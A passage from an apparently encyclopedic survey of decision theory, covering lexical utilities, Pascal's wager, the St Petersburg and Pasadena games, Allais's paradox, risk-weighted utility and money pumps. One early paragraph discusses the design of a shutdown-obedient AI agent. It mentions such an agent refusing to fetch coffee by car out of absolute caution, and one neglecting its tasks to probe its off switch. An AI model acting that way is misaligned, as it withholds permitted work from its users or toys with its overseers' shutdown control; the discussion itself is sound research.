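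Ignoring risks of death below a threshold also violates independence. Suppose someone refuses $10 for a two-in-a-million risk of death, which is above the threshold. If she is instead offered a 40% chance of that deal and otherwise nothing, her risk falls to 0.8 in a million, which is below the threshold, so she accepts. Her preferences still violate continuity as well, because nothing can offset a risk above the threshold. Giving survival a very large but finite weight would restore continuity, but survival would no longer have absolute priority.

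In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use lexical utilities for an artificial agent that should shut down when told to and otherwise do its tasks well. They consider adding a bonus for obedience to the value of the tasks. A finite bonus must exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying, so it becomes too small if there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus makes it impossible to compare two ways of doing a task while obeying, because infinity plus any finite amount is still infinity. A pair of utilities, with obedience compared first and task value second, avoids both problems. They accept that absolute rules can have drawbacks. An agent that gives "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse to fetch coffee by car, since driving might kill someone. They think the shutdown instruction is easier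 to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. However, their model assumes that each act either obeys the instruction or doesn't. If acts could make obedience slightly more or less probable, the drawbacks would return, and the agent might neglect its tasks to keep testing its off switch.

### Pascal's Wager

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God because belief might earn an infinite reward. Suppose that God exists with some positive probability p and that only believers go to heaven. Believing then has infinite expected utility (p × ∞ plus a finite amount), while not believing has finite expected utility.

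Antony Duff pointed out in 1986 that other strategies do just as well as belief in Pascal's wager, and Hájek (2003) developed the objection in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*. Suppose you roll a die and become a believer only if it lands on six. Your chance of heaven is a sixth of what it would be if you simply believed, but a sixth of infinity is still infinity. The same is true of any act that leaves you some chance of ending up a believer, so nearly everything you could do has the same expected utility as belief. An infinite prize makes all gambles that include it equally good, whether the chance of winning is 99% or one in a billion. This violates independence, which implies that a higher chance of a better prize is better.

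*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* replies that someone who rolls a four has the same reason to roll again as she had to roll the first time. If so, she will almost certainly become a believer eventually. But this doesn't explain why a 99% chance of heaven is better than a 1% chance if she must choose between them and can't try again.

The Wager's infinite utility is also in tension with its premise that rational people maximise expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out. The standard theorem supports that premise only if continuity holds, and an infinite prize violates continuity.

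One solution, lexical priority, is to compare the chances of heaven first. Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers defend a version of Pascal's reasoning on which finite consequences matter only when the infinite ones are balanced. This makes belief better than rolling the die, but it has the same drawback as before, since the slightest difference in the chance of heaven outweighs everything on earth. Hyperreal utilities give the same ranking. If heaven is worth ω, a one-in-six chance of it is worth only ω/6. But heaven plus one more pleasant afternoon is then worth ω + 1, so heaven is no longer the best possible thing. Hájek says that all such repairs lead to arguments that are philosophically unsatisfying and unfaithful to Pascal. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, answers him with *relative utilities*, which measure how much better one thing is than another relative to some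 baseline, so heaven does not need a number of its own.

### The St Petersburg game

A gamble can cause similar trouble even if all its prizes are finite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the average, since ½ × 2 = 1, ¼ × 4 = 1 and ⅛ × 8 = 1. There are infinitely many possibilities, so the average is infinite.

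Daniel Bernoulli applied his idea about the diminishing worth of money to this game too. If, for example, doubling a prize always adds the same amount of utility, the ticket is worth only $4. But in 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that if the agent's utility has no upper limit, we can raise the prizes until their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes the expected utility infinite again.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values every dollar equally and values a gamble with finitely many prizes at its expected payout. She also prefers any option that statewise dominates another. If the St. Petersburg game stopped after n tosses and paid nothing when none of them landed heads, a ticket would be worth exactly n dollars to her. The full game statewise dominates the shortened game for every n, so she would rather have a ticket to the full game than any sum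 of money.

Russell and Isaacs show that the ticket isn't infinitely valuable to her either. Suppose Lin values true love more than any sum of money. The ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, so true love is better than the ticket. Anything she could compare with the ticket is either no better than some sum of money, which makes it worse than the ticket, or better than every sum, which makes it better than the ticket. Adding new numbers to the scale doesn't help, because the same argument applies to them. Hyperreal utilities can represent an agent who gives one value absolute priority over another, but they can't assign this ticket a utility.

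Lin's preferences also lead her to lose money. She has a St Petersburg ticket, and a stranger offers her $100 and another St Petersburg ticket, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for it. The round trip to the stranger's house costs $50. Lin thinks the deal is worth it and sets off, but at the stranger's door she learns that the new ticket has won $16. She values her own unplayed ticket at more than $116, so she goes home with it, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the new ticket had won, so she could have saved $50 by staying at home. If she wouldn't have set off, we can tell the same story with the tickets reversed. In a variant, Lin foresees her own choices and pays $50 to avoid hearing the result.

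Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. Suppose a question has a list of possible answers, which may be endless, and each answer has positive probability. If an agent would weakly prefer one option to another whichever answer she learned, she should weakly prefer it now. If some answer would also make the preference strict, she should strictly prefer it now. With finitely many answers, this is equivalent to Savage's principle, given some background assumptions. Lin would prefer her own ticket if she learned what the stranger's had won, whatever the amount, and she would prefer the stranger's if she learned what her own had won. The principle therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

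### The Pasadena game

In 2004 Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described a game that has no expected value, finite or infinite. As in the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is odd and pays that amount if n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | St Petersburg prize | Adds to average | Pasadena prize | Adds to average |
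|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 1 | $2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 1 | −$2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 1 | $2.67 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 1 | −$4 | −1/4 |

If we add the last column from top to bottom, we get 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which comes to about 0.69. If we take one gain followed by two losses each time, we get 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which comes to about 0.35. Both sums include every term exactly once. A theorem by Bernhard Riemann implies that we can order the terms to get any total we like. The total depends on the order because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. The definition of a lottery doesn't specify an order, so expected utility theory doesn't determine what anyone should pay for the game, or whether they should accept it for free.

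Even so, a game that always pays $1 more than the Pasadena game is clearly better than it. Mark Colyvan made the same point about the "Petrograd" game, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game, although both have an infinite average. His *relative expectation theory* (2008) subtracts one game's prizes from the other's in each possible state, then averages the differences. In both examples, the difference is 1 in every state, so the average is 1 and the higher-paying game is better.

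Comparing two gambles by the average difference between their prizes works when that average exists. It doesn't exist for the Pasadena game and a sure payment, because subtracting a fixed sum from each prize still leaves the game without an average. It also doesn't exist for two St Petersburg tickets that depend on different coins, although the tickets seem equally good because they give the same chance of each prize.

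Adding the rule that gambles with the same chances of the same prizes are equally good creates a problem. Suppose X is a St Petersburg ticket and we toss one more coin. Ticket Y pays $2 if this coin lands heads and twice X's prize if it lands tails, while ticket Z does the reverse. Y and Z each have a ½ chance of paying $2, a ¼ chance of $4, a ⅛ chance of $8 and so on, just as X does. But Y and Z together always pay $2 more than two copies of X, so if Y and Z were each worth exactly as much as X, the extra $2 would be worth nothing.

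In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove that an agent with coherent values can't be indifferent between all gambles of this kind. This is a problem for Colyvan's theory and also for von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which treats options as lotteries and so doesn't let agents distinguish between X, Y and Z.

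### Tiny probabilities of enormous values

An upper and a lower limit on utility would rule out both games, because prizes with utilities that keep doubling would eventually exceed any limit. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) examine the drawbacks of accepting a limit and of rejecting one. In their story, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives you a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade seems clearly worth making. After 50,000 trades, you have less than a one in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life, and you die that night.

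A theory is *reckless* if, for any sure finite gain and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger finite gain at that probability is better. It is *timid* if, however strictly we define a slight decrease in probability, there are cases in which no increase in a finite gain can make up for such a decrease. If a theory isn't timid, we can always make up for a slight decrease in probability by making the gain larger. A finite number of slight decreases will take us from certainty to any positive probability. If each step is an improvement, transitivity implies that the last gamble is better than the sure gain we started with, which makes the theory reckless. We therefore have to accept timidity or recklessness, or give up transitivity. For someone who maximises expected utility, recklessness is the same as having no upper limit on the utility of finite gains, and timidity is the same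 as having one.

Beckstead and Thomas give several arguments against timidity. One starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we could instead save 10,000 lives in 99% of the winning cases and 999 in the other 1%. This seems much better, since we would almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst one fewer. If we make the same kind of change 1,000 times, we end up with a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise save nobody. If a timid theory denies that this is better than the original 10% chance, it has to reject one of the steps.

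A limit on utility also makes choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. If distant galaxies contained many wonderful lives long ago, the world might already be close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter. Choices about risk can also look strange near the limit. Suppose a coin flip gives someone 10¹⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years would take her extremely close to the limit, she might refuse to extend them to 10⁸⁰ in exchange for one more second of misery on tails.

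Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. But almost any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. "Ten more happy years" might have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go has a tiny probability, so we would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by using the best and worst extremes of a gamble only to break ties. Even then, if a prize's probability is just below the threshold, winning it instead of a trivial prize can't make up for a decrease in probability of two trillionths of a percent. Thresholds for absolute prohibitions have the same problem, but here it affects ordinary goods.

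Recklessness leads back to the St Petersburg game, even without expected utility theory. For any gain x₀, recklessness guarantees a gain x₁ such that a ½ chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, then a gain x₂ such that a ¼ chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Suppose a gamble gives x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼ and so on. It is at least as good as a ¼ chance of x₂ and otherwise nothing, so it is better than x₁. By the same argument, it is better than every one of its prizes. The gamble would therefore be better than itself, given the seemingly obvious principle that a gamble is better than another if it is better than each of the other's prizes. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a reckless theory has to reject either this principle or the even more compelling one that an option is at least as good as another if it is certain to turn out at least as well.

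A reckless agent is also likely to become obsessed with infinite prizes. She already prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite gain to any given sure gain, and an infinite gain would be better still. So she prefers any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to every finite gain. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they spend almost everything on research into infinite value because they can't be completely certain that the research will fail.

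Rejecting recklessness may not be enough to avoid it. Suppose someone has a little confidence in a reckless moral theory, and she and all the theories she takes seriously rank options by expected utility. If she follows these theories whenever they agree, then by Harsanyi's theorem her utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with a positive weight on each. If one function in the sum has no upper limit, the sum has none either, unless another theory happens to cancel it out. She therefore has to be reckless too, even if her confidence in the reckless theory is one in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this could also be a reason not to use expected utility theory for moral uncertainty.

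### Limits at every level

Some theorists have kept unbounded utility by restricting the gambles they consider. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) extends Savage's and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theories to unbounded utilities. The method covers gambles with finite averages, such as those whose prizes follow a normal distribution. This is enough for most practical purposes, but Lin can't use it to decide what to do with her ticket.

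Russell and Isaacs instead ask which preferences avoid Lin's losses. They extend the independence axiom to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. They show that, for complete and transitive preferences, this stronger axiom is equivalent to ordinary independence plus a condition they call *Limitedness*. Limitedness rules out any infinite sequence of options in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. One option is at least twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the baseline is at least as good as getting the second for certain.

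Limitedness doesn't require continuity. In their example, Maggie thinks going to the aquarium is infinitely better than going to the park, relative to staying at home. She ranks gambles by their chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park to break ties. Her preferences have the same structure as those over A, B and C, and they satisfy the stronger axiom. More generally, Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that preferences satisfy this axiom exactly when lexically ordered lists of bounded utilities can represent them. The lists may continue beyond infinitely many places. Lin's losses therefore come from value that grows without limit, not from infinite value as such.

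The theorem allows someone to give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever, but it rules out priorities that rise forever, with each day infinitely more important than the one before. Russell and Isaacs find this surprising and don't claim that it is intuitive, but they accept it because it follows from the stronger axiom. They support that axiom with the same arguments that people give for ordinary independence, such as that a rational agent shouldn't end up with a dominated option just because she learned something, and that she shouldn't pay to avoid information. Anyone who rejects those arguments for infinite lists of possibilities needs to explain why they work for finite ones.

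Russell and Isaacs also say they are unsure, because there are strong arguments on the other side. Vann McGee argued that a limit on utility would sometimes require us to give up a thousand years of utter happiness in the far future for a Snickers bar today. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance, however small, of living longer, provided the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they let someone construct a St Petersburg gamble for him and exploit him as the stranger exploits Lin.

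### Requiring only stochastic dominance

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) proposes a much weaker requirement, that a rational agent has to reject an option only if another one stochastically dominates it. Lin then doesn't have to prefer her unplayed ticket to $116. The ticket could pay far more, but it has only a 1 in 64 chance of paying more than $116, so neither option dominates the other. The Petrograd game is still better than the St Petersburg game, because it always pays one unit more, and St Petersburg tickets that depend on different coins are equally good.

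Stochastic dominance seems too weak for ordinary decisions, since it allows someone to prefer one sure unit of value to an even chance of three units. Tarsney's answer relies on uncertainty about the rest of the world. Suppose an agent cares about the total value in the world, most of which she can't affect. For any total T, the sure unit brings the world up to T if the rest of the world falls short by at most one unit. The gamble covers a shortfall of up to three units, but only half the time. If she is so uncertain that shortfalls of zero to one, one to two, and two to three units each have about the same probability q, the sure unit raises her chance of reaching T by q, while the gamble raises it by half of 3q, or 1.5q. If this is true of every T, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure unit, although neither would dominate the other without the uncertainty about the rest of the world.

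This works only if the probabilities fall off slowly towards both extremes. Otherwise, the three shortfalls will not be about equally probable when T is very large or very small. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* suggests that we are probably extremely uncertain about how much moral value the universe contains. If so, many choices that maximise expected value are rationally required, even without assuming that we should maximise it.

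The requirement doesn't cover the most extreme gambles. Suppose the agent's uncertainty spreads over about 10¹² units, so q is about 10⁻¹² for middling totals. A gamble with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success can't raise her chance of reaching any total by more than 10⁻²⁰, however large its prize. The sure unit raises her chance of reaching middling totals by more than that, so the gamble doesn't dominate it, and she may refuse the gamble. If the prize is large enough, the sure unit doesn't dominate the gamble either, so she may also accept.

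The proposal's main weakness is that it requires so little of someone who is certain about the rest of the world. If she knew exactly how much value there was elsewhere, she could rationally take one sure unit over a 99% chance of a million. The right choice here would then depend on how much she knew about remote galaxies, and Beckstead and Thomas object to timid theories because they depend on distant facts in a similar way.

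## Attitudes to risk that break the independence axiom

An agent whose preferences have gaps, or who gives one value absolute priority, can still satisfy independence. She then ranks gambles by expected values of some kind. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais argued that sensible people may violate independence, because they care about how a gamble's prizes are spread as well as each prize and its probability.

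### Allais's two choices

Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets at random. You choose between gambles A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain and B might leave them with nothing. They also prefer D to C. They will probably win nothing either way, and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. (Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs.)

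No utility function fits both preferences. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then

u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m) + 0.01u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

If D has a higher expected utility than C, then

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($0) gives

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m),

which is the opposite. The contradiction holds whatever the three utilities are, so a very low utility for $0 doesn't remove it.

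The table shows where independence fails. On tickets 12–100, A and B both pay $1 million, while C and D both pay $0. Changing the $1 million to $0 on those tickets turns A into C and B into D. Independence, like Savage's sure-thing principle, implies that this change can't reverse a person's preference.

Allais's second example, the *common-ratio effect*, instead scales down the chances of winning by the same factor in both options. In a well-known version, people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is a one-in-four chance of facing the first, so these preferences also violate independence.

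### How common the pattern is

Mongin (2019) traces the example to a 1952 conference on risk in Paris and reconstructs how Allais used it to argue about what it is rational to prefer. Decision theorists did not generally treat the example as an experimental refutation of expected utility theory until the late 1970s.

The experimental evidence for the Allais paradox is less secure than its fame suggests. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the finding fragile. An earlier manuscript by Blavatskyy and colleagues, covering 83 experiments and 9,152 pairs of answers, lists each result. When the prizes were imaginary, people who chose A and D outnumbered those who made the reverse choices, B and C, by about three to one. When the prizes were real, the reverse pattern was slightly more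 common. However, experiments with huge prizes rarely pay them, so it is hard to separate the effect of real money from the effect of smaller sums.

The strength of Allais's pattern also depends on how the gambles are presented and on their prizes and probabilities. In 1989 John Conlisk gave 236 people the standard version, and 44% of them showed the pattern, against 7% who showed the reverse. When he presented the gambles to another 212 people as a series of steps, 11% showed the pattern and 17% the reverse. The pattern is stronger when the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the risky option splits the probability it takes from the middle prize about evenly between the top prize and nothing, rather than ten to one as in Allais's B. In one experiment with a nearly even split, 56% of participants gave the reverse answers.

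Economists also disagree about whether random error could produce these results. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility and slightly prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but might choose wrongly 10% of the time. Dividing all the chances by four makes the difference in expected utility a quarter as large, so they might now choose wrongly 40% of the time. If the errors are independent, 36% of people (0.9 × 0.4) will show the common-ratio effect and only 6% (0.1 × 0.6) the reverse, although nobody's preferences violate the independence axiom. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) therefore asked 900 participants to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common-ratio preference.

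*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) replies that valuations can be biased too, and proposes a stricter test on choices, which counts an effect only if the majority switches from the safe option to the risky one. In the example above, the majority chooses the safe option both times (90%, then 60%), so the test finds no effect. Of 143 earlier common-ratio experiments, 41% pass this test and 7% show the reverse. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, 115 students in Zurich made each of 18 choices 11 times. People decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times helped to distinguish preferences from errors. Both of Allais's effects remained for many students.

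*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, which tested 2,102 people on 20 widely varied combinations of probabilities. Both of Allais's effects appeared near his own numbers. Over much of the remaining range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the pattern in A, B, C and D was markedly reversed. Some people therefore violate independence, but not always in the direction of Allais's example.

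### Weighting gains by risk

Expected utility theory explains caution about money by the shape of the utility function, as Bernoulli did. But people can be cautious for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only with a utility function on which the second cup adds less than the first.

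Explaining the refusal of small bets by the falling value of extra money also has strange consequences for large bets. In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. The value of extra money would have to fall so fast that no gain could make up for an even chance of losing $1,000.

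Allais proposed adding a measure of riskiness to a gamble's expected utility, based on how widely its utilities are spread and how lopsided the spread is. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* instead changes how the utilities are combined. Her *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) treats attitude to risk as a third component of rational choice, alongside utilities and probabilities.

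List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, and let qᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. The gamble's value is

REU = u(x₁) + r(q₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

We start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each further gain in utility, multiplied by r(q), where q is the chance of getting at least that much. The *risk function* r never falls as q rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, this is the expected utility formula used for the three holidays in the discussion of dominance. If r(q) = q², the agent gives uncertain gains less weight than expected utility does. An even chance of two cups of coffee or none is then worth (½)² × 2 = 0.5 to the second coffee drinker, which is less than the 1 she gets from a sure cup, even though she values both cups equally.

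Now give $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let r(q) = q².

| Gamble | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 |

The risk-weighted values rank A above B and D above C, as the people in Allais's example do. In both choices, the riskier gamble offers a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million, which adds 0.01 to its value. It also lowers the chance of getting at least $1 million by one percentage point. This subtracts 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%.

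The same risk function avoids Rabin's problem. Suppose every dollar has the same utility. An even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 is worth −100 + ¼ × 210 = −47.5, so the agent refuses it. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining more than $3,000.

In Buchak's theory, each outcome still has a single utility, and only the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Each gamble also gets a single number, so preferences are complete and transitive. But that number is not the gamble's expected utility, and we can't infer an outcome's utility from one gamble alone. Suppose Paris has utility 1 and the village 0, and a traveller is indifferent between Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village. Under expected utility theory, Rome's utility for her is 0.7. In Buchak's theory with r(q) = q², it is 0.49.

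We can still separate her utilities from her attitude to risk by using gambles in which the possible states rank in the same order. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that pays $200 on heads and $0 on tails and one that pays $150 on heads and $10 on tails. She is also indifferent between a gamble that pays $200 on heads and $10 on tails and one that pays $150 on heads and $25 on tails. Heads is the better result in all four gambles, so the weights on heads and tails stay the same. Raising the tails prize from $0 to $10 therefore adds as much utility as raising it from $10 to $25, because each makes up for the drop from $200 to $150 on heads.

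Buchak's axioms keep the sure-thing principle only for gambles that rank the states in the same order. Allais's four gambles do not, since tickets 12–100 do better than ticket 1 in B but worse in C. If r always rises with the chance, as q² does, the agent also respects stochastic dominance, because raising her chance of reaching any level of utility raises the gamble's value.

With a function like q², losing one percentage point of probability matters most when the outcome is nearly certain. Such a function can therefore produce Allais's pattern but never the reverse pattern, which McGranaghan and colleagues found with other probabilities. Their finding counts against the function as a description of most people's choices, but not against Buchak's claim that such an attitude to risk is rationally permissible.

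### Describing outcomes more finely

Defenders of independence can call Allais's preferences irrational, or argue that the preferences satisfy the axiom once we describe the outcomes properly. Getting nothing from B is worse than getting nothing from D, because someone who chose B would regret turning down a sure million. If "$0" and "$0 with regret" are different outcomes, B and D no longer pay the same on ticket 1, and the contradiction disappears.

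The amount of regret needed to make A better than B depends on the other utilities. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, A is better only if "$0 with regret" has a utility below −9. Regret would then have to lower utility by more than nine times the difference between $0 and $1 million. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.11, any utility below −0.1 for "$0 with regret" is enough.

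One objection is that unlimited redescription would let almost any preferences satisfy independence, just as it can make any cyclic preferences transitive. John Broome distinguishes two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, but this requires an account of what it is rational to care about, which the axioms don't provide. Redescription also requires people to have preferences about impossible options. A person must be able to compare gambles that include "$0 with regret at turning down a sure million", even when nobody has offered her a sure million, for expected utility theory to apply to the new outcomes.

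In Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson's theory, people can value facts about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Someone can then prefer winning nothing after turning down another gamble to winning nothing after turning down a sure million. This preference doesn't depend on whether she feels regret, so the theory doesn't need to count regret as part of the prize.

These explanations don't cover everyone, though they may be right about some people. The second coffee drinker may simply want a guaranteed cup, without expecting to regret losing the toss. Her preference is then about the whole gamble, not how any one result would feel. It's also unclear whether certainty itself attracts people to A. In laboratory experiments, Stecher and co-authors (2020) found support for an aversion to receiving nothing, but little or no evidence of a special liking for certainty. Allais's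 example can't separate the two, because A is both the only certain option and the only one that can't pay $0.

### A money pump for Allais preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends independence by arguing that Allais's preferences can lead someone to pay for what she could have kept for free, even if she knows in advance every offer she will get. He does not assume that these preferences look wrong in themselves.

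Suppose she has a ticket that gives her gamble C if a fair coin lands heads and gamble B if it lands tails. After the toss but before the draw, an exploiter will offer her a swap for a small fee, say $2.

| Coin | She has | She can pay $2 to swap it for |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | C | D |
| Tails | B | A |

She prefers D to C and A to B by more than the fee, so she knows that she will pay $2 however the coin lands. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to cancel the later offers for $1. If she accepts, she keeps her original ticket, which gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If she refuses and then makes the swap, she will have D or A with equal probability, which gives her exactly the same chances. She therefore pays $1 to avoid paying $2, although she could have kept her original ticket for free by turning down every offer.

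Paying the $1 is sensible given what she expects to do later, so Gustafsson criticizes the preferences that put her in this position. The argument assumes that she predicts her later choices and takes them into account, that she would pay some small fee to get any option she strictly prefers, and that she prefers the same chances of the same prizes at a lower price. Even a cautious person can accept these assumptions. They are enough to rule out Allais's preferences, but to establish the whole independence axiom, Gustafsson also needs completeness, transitivity and a form of stochastic dominance.

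The most disputed assumption is *Decision-Tree Separability*, under which the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Someone who makes *resolute choices* rejects it. She plans at the start to turn down every offer, and she keeps to the plan after the toss because it gives her the original ticket for free, which is better than anything else she could expect to end up with.

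Gustafsson replies that she no longer has this reason when she has to act on it. If the coin lands tails, she can have B for nothing or A for $2, and she prefers A. Choosing B would go against her own preference, which is supposed to include everything she cares about. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she in effect admits that the original ones were faulty. She might say that she also cares about keeping to her plans or not being exploited. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about these for their own sake, since missed opportunities are sunk costs.

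An Allais chooser can reasonably ask why she should accept separability over time when she rejects something very similar at a single moment. She thinks the value of a prize on one ticket can depend on what the other tickets would have paid. If so, the value of a swap after tails might depend on what she would have had after heads. But this is harder to believe once the coin has landed tails, because heads can no longer happen. To keep to her plan, she must then turn down a sure million, less $2, for a gamble she would refuse if she were offered the same two options without the earlier coin toss.

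## Choosing when no option is best

Someone who follows Buchak's theory violates independence but still gives each gamble a single number, so any finite menu contains a gamble at least as good as all the others. An agent whose preferences have gaps may face a menu with no such option. The student who can't rank law and music doesn't regard either career as at least as good as the other, but she still has to do something after she graduates. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging their options.

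Sen distinguishes two standards for a choice. An option is *optimal* if the agent regards it as at least as good as every available option. It is *maximal* if she prefers no available option to it. When the student can choose only between Law and Music, neither is optimal and both are maximal. If Law+ becomes available, Law+ and Music are maximal, but Law no longer is, because she prefers Law+ to it. For an agent with complete preferences, the two standards coincide.

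In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it has no reason to choose one over the other. If it is indifferent between them, both are optimal. If it can't compare them, both are maximal but neither is optimal. Starving is not maximal, because the ass prefers either haystack to starving.

Every finite menu has a maximal option as long as strict preference contains no cycles. We can find one by starting with any option and moving to another whenever the agent prefers it. Without cycles, we never return to an option we have left, so on a finite menu we eventually reach a maximal option. An infinite menu may have none. For example, if someone can have any sum of money she names, she will prefer a larger sum to whichever one she names.

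### Levi's stricter test

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, describes an academic, Klaus, who has to book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether she prefers vegetarian food or meat. One restaurant specialises in each, and another serves both but less well. Suppose Klaus has two utility functions, one for each taste the guest might have:

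| Restaurant | Guest prefers vegetarian food | Guest prefers meat |
|---|---|---|
| X (vegetarian) | 10 | 0 |
| Y (steakhouse) | 0 | 10 |
| Z (both) | 4 | 4 |

Klaus has a gap between every two restaurants, so all three are maximal. But Z is not best on either function or on any weighted average of them. If vegetarian food gets weight w and meat gets 1 − w, X is worth 10w, Y is worth 10(1 − w) and Z is worth 4. The larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, which is more than Z's 4.

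The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a test that excludes Z. An option is *E-admissible* (the E stands for "expectation") if it has the highest expected value on at least one of the agent's utility functions. The test also works for imprecise beliefs. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* states it for imprecise beliefs and utilities together, so that an option passes if it has the highest expected value on some permitted pair of a probability function and a utility function.

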